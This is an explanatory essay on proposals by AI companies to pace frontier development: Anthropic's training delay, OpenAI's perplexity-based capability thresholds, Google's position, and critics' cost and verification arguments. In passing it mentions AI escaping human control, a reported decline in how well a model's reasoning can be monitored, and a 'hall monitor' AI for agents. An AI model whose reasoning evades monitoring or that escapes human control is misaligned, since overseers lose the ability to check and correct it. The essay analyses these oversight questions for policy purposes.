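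Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety and security research. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and wants to use each one immediately to help build the next. A 14-day wait leaves the newest model available for 106 of those days, or 88% of the time. A 60-day wait leaves it available 50% of the time, and a 90-day wait 25%. Older models can go on helping throughout, so research would slow by less than the share of time lost, especially if the newest model were only slightly better. Fourteen days may be enough for a first look at a model, but it would do little to slow a race between companies.

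Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. It said it needed at least six weeks to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said in a note that they would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

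Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so the delay would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of that lead. If the lead is only four months, as Epoch AI estimated for closed models over open ones in early 2026, the delay would use up about a third of it. He therefore combines pacing with export controls, which he hopes will preserve enough of a lead to use some of it for safety.

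A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safeguards improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold of capability. Amodei worries mostly about models that companies haven't made safe, while Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

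That requires some way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests **perplexity**, alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

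Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so it is attractive for setting thresholds. But it depends on the text and on how a model divides that text into pieces, so competitors would have to use the same hidden text and a common unit. OpenAI published the figures for its base models, which have had only pretraining. Perplexity may miss much of what a model gains afterwards, because later training can make it much better at mathematics or cyberattacks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while putting more effort into later training.

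Publishing the figure is still a useful kind of openness, because competitors learn how far OpenAI has got but not how it got there. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need this kind of information to notice when a rival has stopped holding back. OpenAI also wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. That is a surprisingly strict test for OpenAI to propose, since it had reported a substantial decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

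### Google's position

Hassabis doesn't appear to have published a comparable statement on 30 November. Two days earlier, he and Musk had discussed a "hall monitor" AI that would keep groups of agents within bounds (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis float ‘hall monitor-type’ AI*). Such a monitor might have been useful at OpenAI in July, but it is a safety tool for a single developer and has no bearing on pace.

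Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind, talked about going faster in an interview with the Financial Times. He said that models were increasingly helping to build their successors and that this explained the recent jump in Gemini's abilities. He said Google would keep humans in charge of the process, but that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 that autumn and regained much of the ground it had lost.

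Google can consistently support a common body and refuse to slow down alone. A company may sincerely want a rule for everyone and still see no point in following it before the others do, particularly if it has just caught up. But Google does not seem to have announced a delay like Anthropic's or a pause like OpenAI's, so the main evidence for its commitment to pacing is what Hassabis has said, and he no longer decides when Gemini's next version starts training.

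### Whether outsiders can check a delay

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to start, and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. It had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its October share sale.

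That earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, as the blog acknowledges, because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus. But the disclosure doesn't show how much progress Anthropic gave up. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and customers were not yet waiting for the delayed model.

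An embedded evaluator could settle some of this by confirming the planned and actual dates of a training run and checking how much computing power the company moved to other capability research in the meantime. Publishing a yes-or-no answer would reveal much less to competitors than publishing the training plan.

Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough, and says only a law can ensure everyone complies. He has more faith in companies voluntarily copying good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This tactic is a plausible use of the competition for staff that Bostrom described, though the evidence is Amodei's recollection. It should work much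 better for a practice that attracts researchers than for one that delays their work. Amodei concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### What the critics say

Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to a small group of companies writing the rules. The best reply is to let more companies write them, and Cohere's signature on the Paris call suggests that Gomez accepts common standards when governments and smaller developers take part. The planned Authority has so far offered much less participation, since three of the richest developers designed it and had not decided who else could join.

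In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the harsher accusation that Anthropic was using fear to capture regulators. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission later made a similar point about moats. Amodei and his colleagues stand to gain from some rules. But Anthropic has asked for a power to halt its own training, for state laws that could be stricter than federal ones, and for continued liability in court. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would more likely ask for one weak federal rule that overrode the states.

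Zuckerberg opposed a new regulator and implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He is right that a company can delay a dangerous model without anyone's permission, and acting alone avoids the antitrust risk of an agreement. But a company that makes the wrong decision can harm people who had no say in it, and one company's good judgment doesn't stop a less careful competitor.

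Other critics want stronger measures. Connor Leahy, a campaigner against superintelligence, wants governments to prohibit it and not to "give industry regulatory power". Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that a standards body could verify or enforce even a slowdown, and favours an international treaty. If the danger is as great as they believe, voluntary tests are inadequate. But a treaty would need ways of measuring models and checking what companies do, and the Authority could develop some of those while governments negotiate. Politicians might, however, treat the Authority as a reason not to act. Lehane has helpfully said that industry standards shouldn't replace mandatory safeguards, though his statement doesn't bind OpenAI or anyone else.

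Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but did not discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off. Officials could indeed abuse the power to halt training for political ends. Amodei says the authorities should follow clear procedures, and a law could also require them to publish their reasons, set time limits and allow a quick appeal to a court.

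### Who could afford the rules

The most common objection is that safety rules entrench the largest companies. AI Central argues that open-weight developers, middle-sized competitors and independent researchers would have to pay for systems that the signatories of the White House accord already have. The argument depends on whether the cost of these systems is fixed, meaning about the same for a small company as for a large one.

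Suppose audits, a verification team and paperwork cost $50 million a year. Alphabet expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, so this would add about 0.02%. The same cost would take a quarter of a start-up's $200 million budget. The actual cost is unknown, since nobody has settled what an audit must include, but at other prices the start-up would still spend a much larger share of its budget than Alphabet.

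Not all the proposed rules work this way. The table gives a rough judgment of each:

| Requirement | How the cost behaves | Who would find it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee and verification team | Mostly fixed | Small companies |
| Outside tests and audits | Partly fixed, then repeated for each frontier model | Small companies that release often |
| Secure computing clusters | Rises with the amount of computing, from a high minimum | Companies that rent shared computers |
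| Watching for misuse and shutting a model down | Manageable for a hosted service | Open-weight developers, who can't control other people's copies |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Rises with the revenue and lead at stake | The leading companies |

The waiting period weakens the charge that these rules would entrench the leading company. It applies to models that greatly advance capabilities, so a company some months behind could keep working while the leader waited. A narrower gap is itself a danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it doesn't protect the leader. The requirement to shut a model down is a much better example of a rule that could exclude competitors, because open-weight developers couldn't comply with it.

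Small companies would avoid the fixed costs entirely if the rules applied only to frontier models. Training a frontier model is already so expensive that most companies able to do it could also pay for an audit, and the independent researchers AI Central worries about don't train such models. Who stays exempt depends largely on how the threshold changes. If it stays at a fixed level of capability, cheaper methods will bring small developers above it within a few years, or sooner if they build on open-weight models that trail the frontier by months. If it rises with the frontier, small developers will stay exempt, but so will models that would have counted as dangerous a year earlier.

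For a danger such as help with biological weapons, the fixed threshold is safer, because a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Governments could then reduce the burden on small developers in other ways. CAISI could test their models at public expense. A standards body could base its fees on revenue, as FINRA largely does, and accept cheaper tests that find the same faults. The largest developers have less reason to look for such tests, which is an argument for giving smaller companies and outside researchers a vote on the standards, and for letting a public agency set the threshold.
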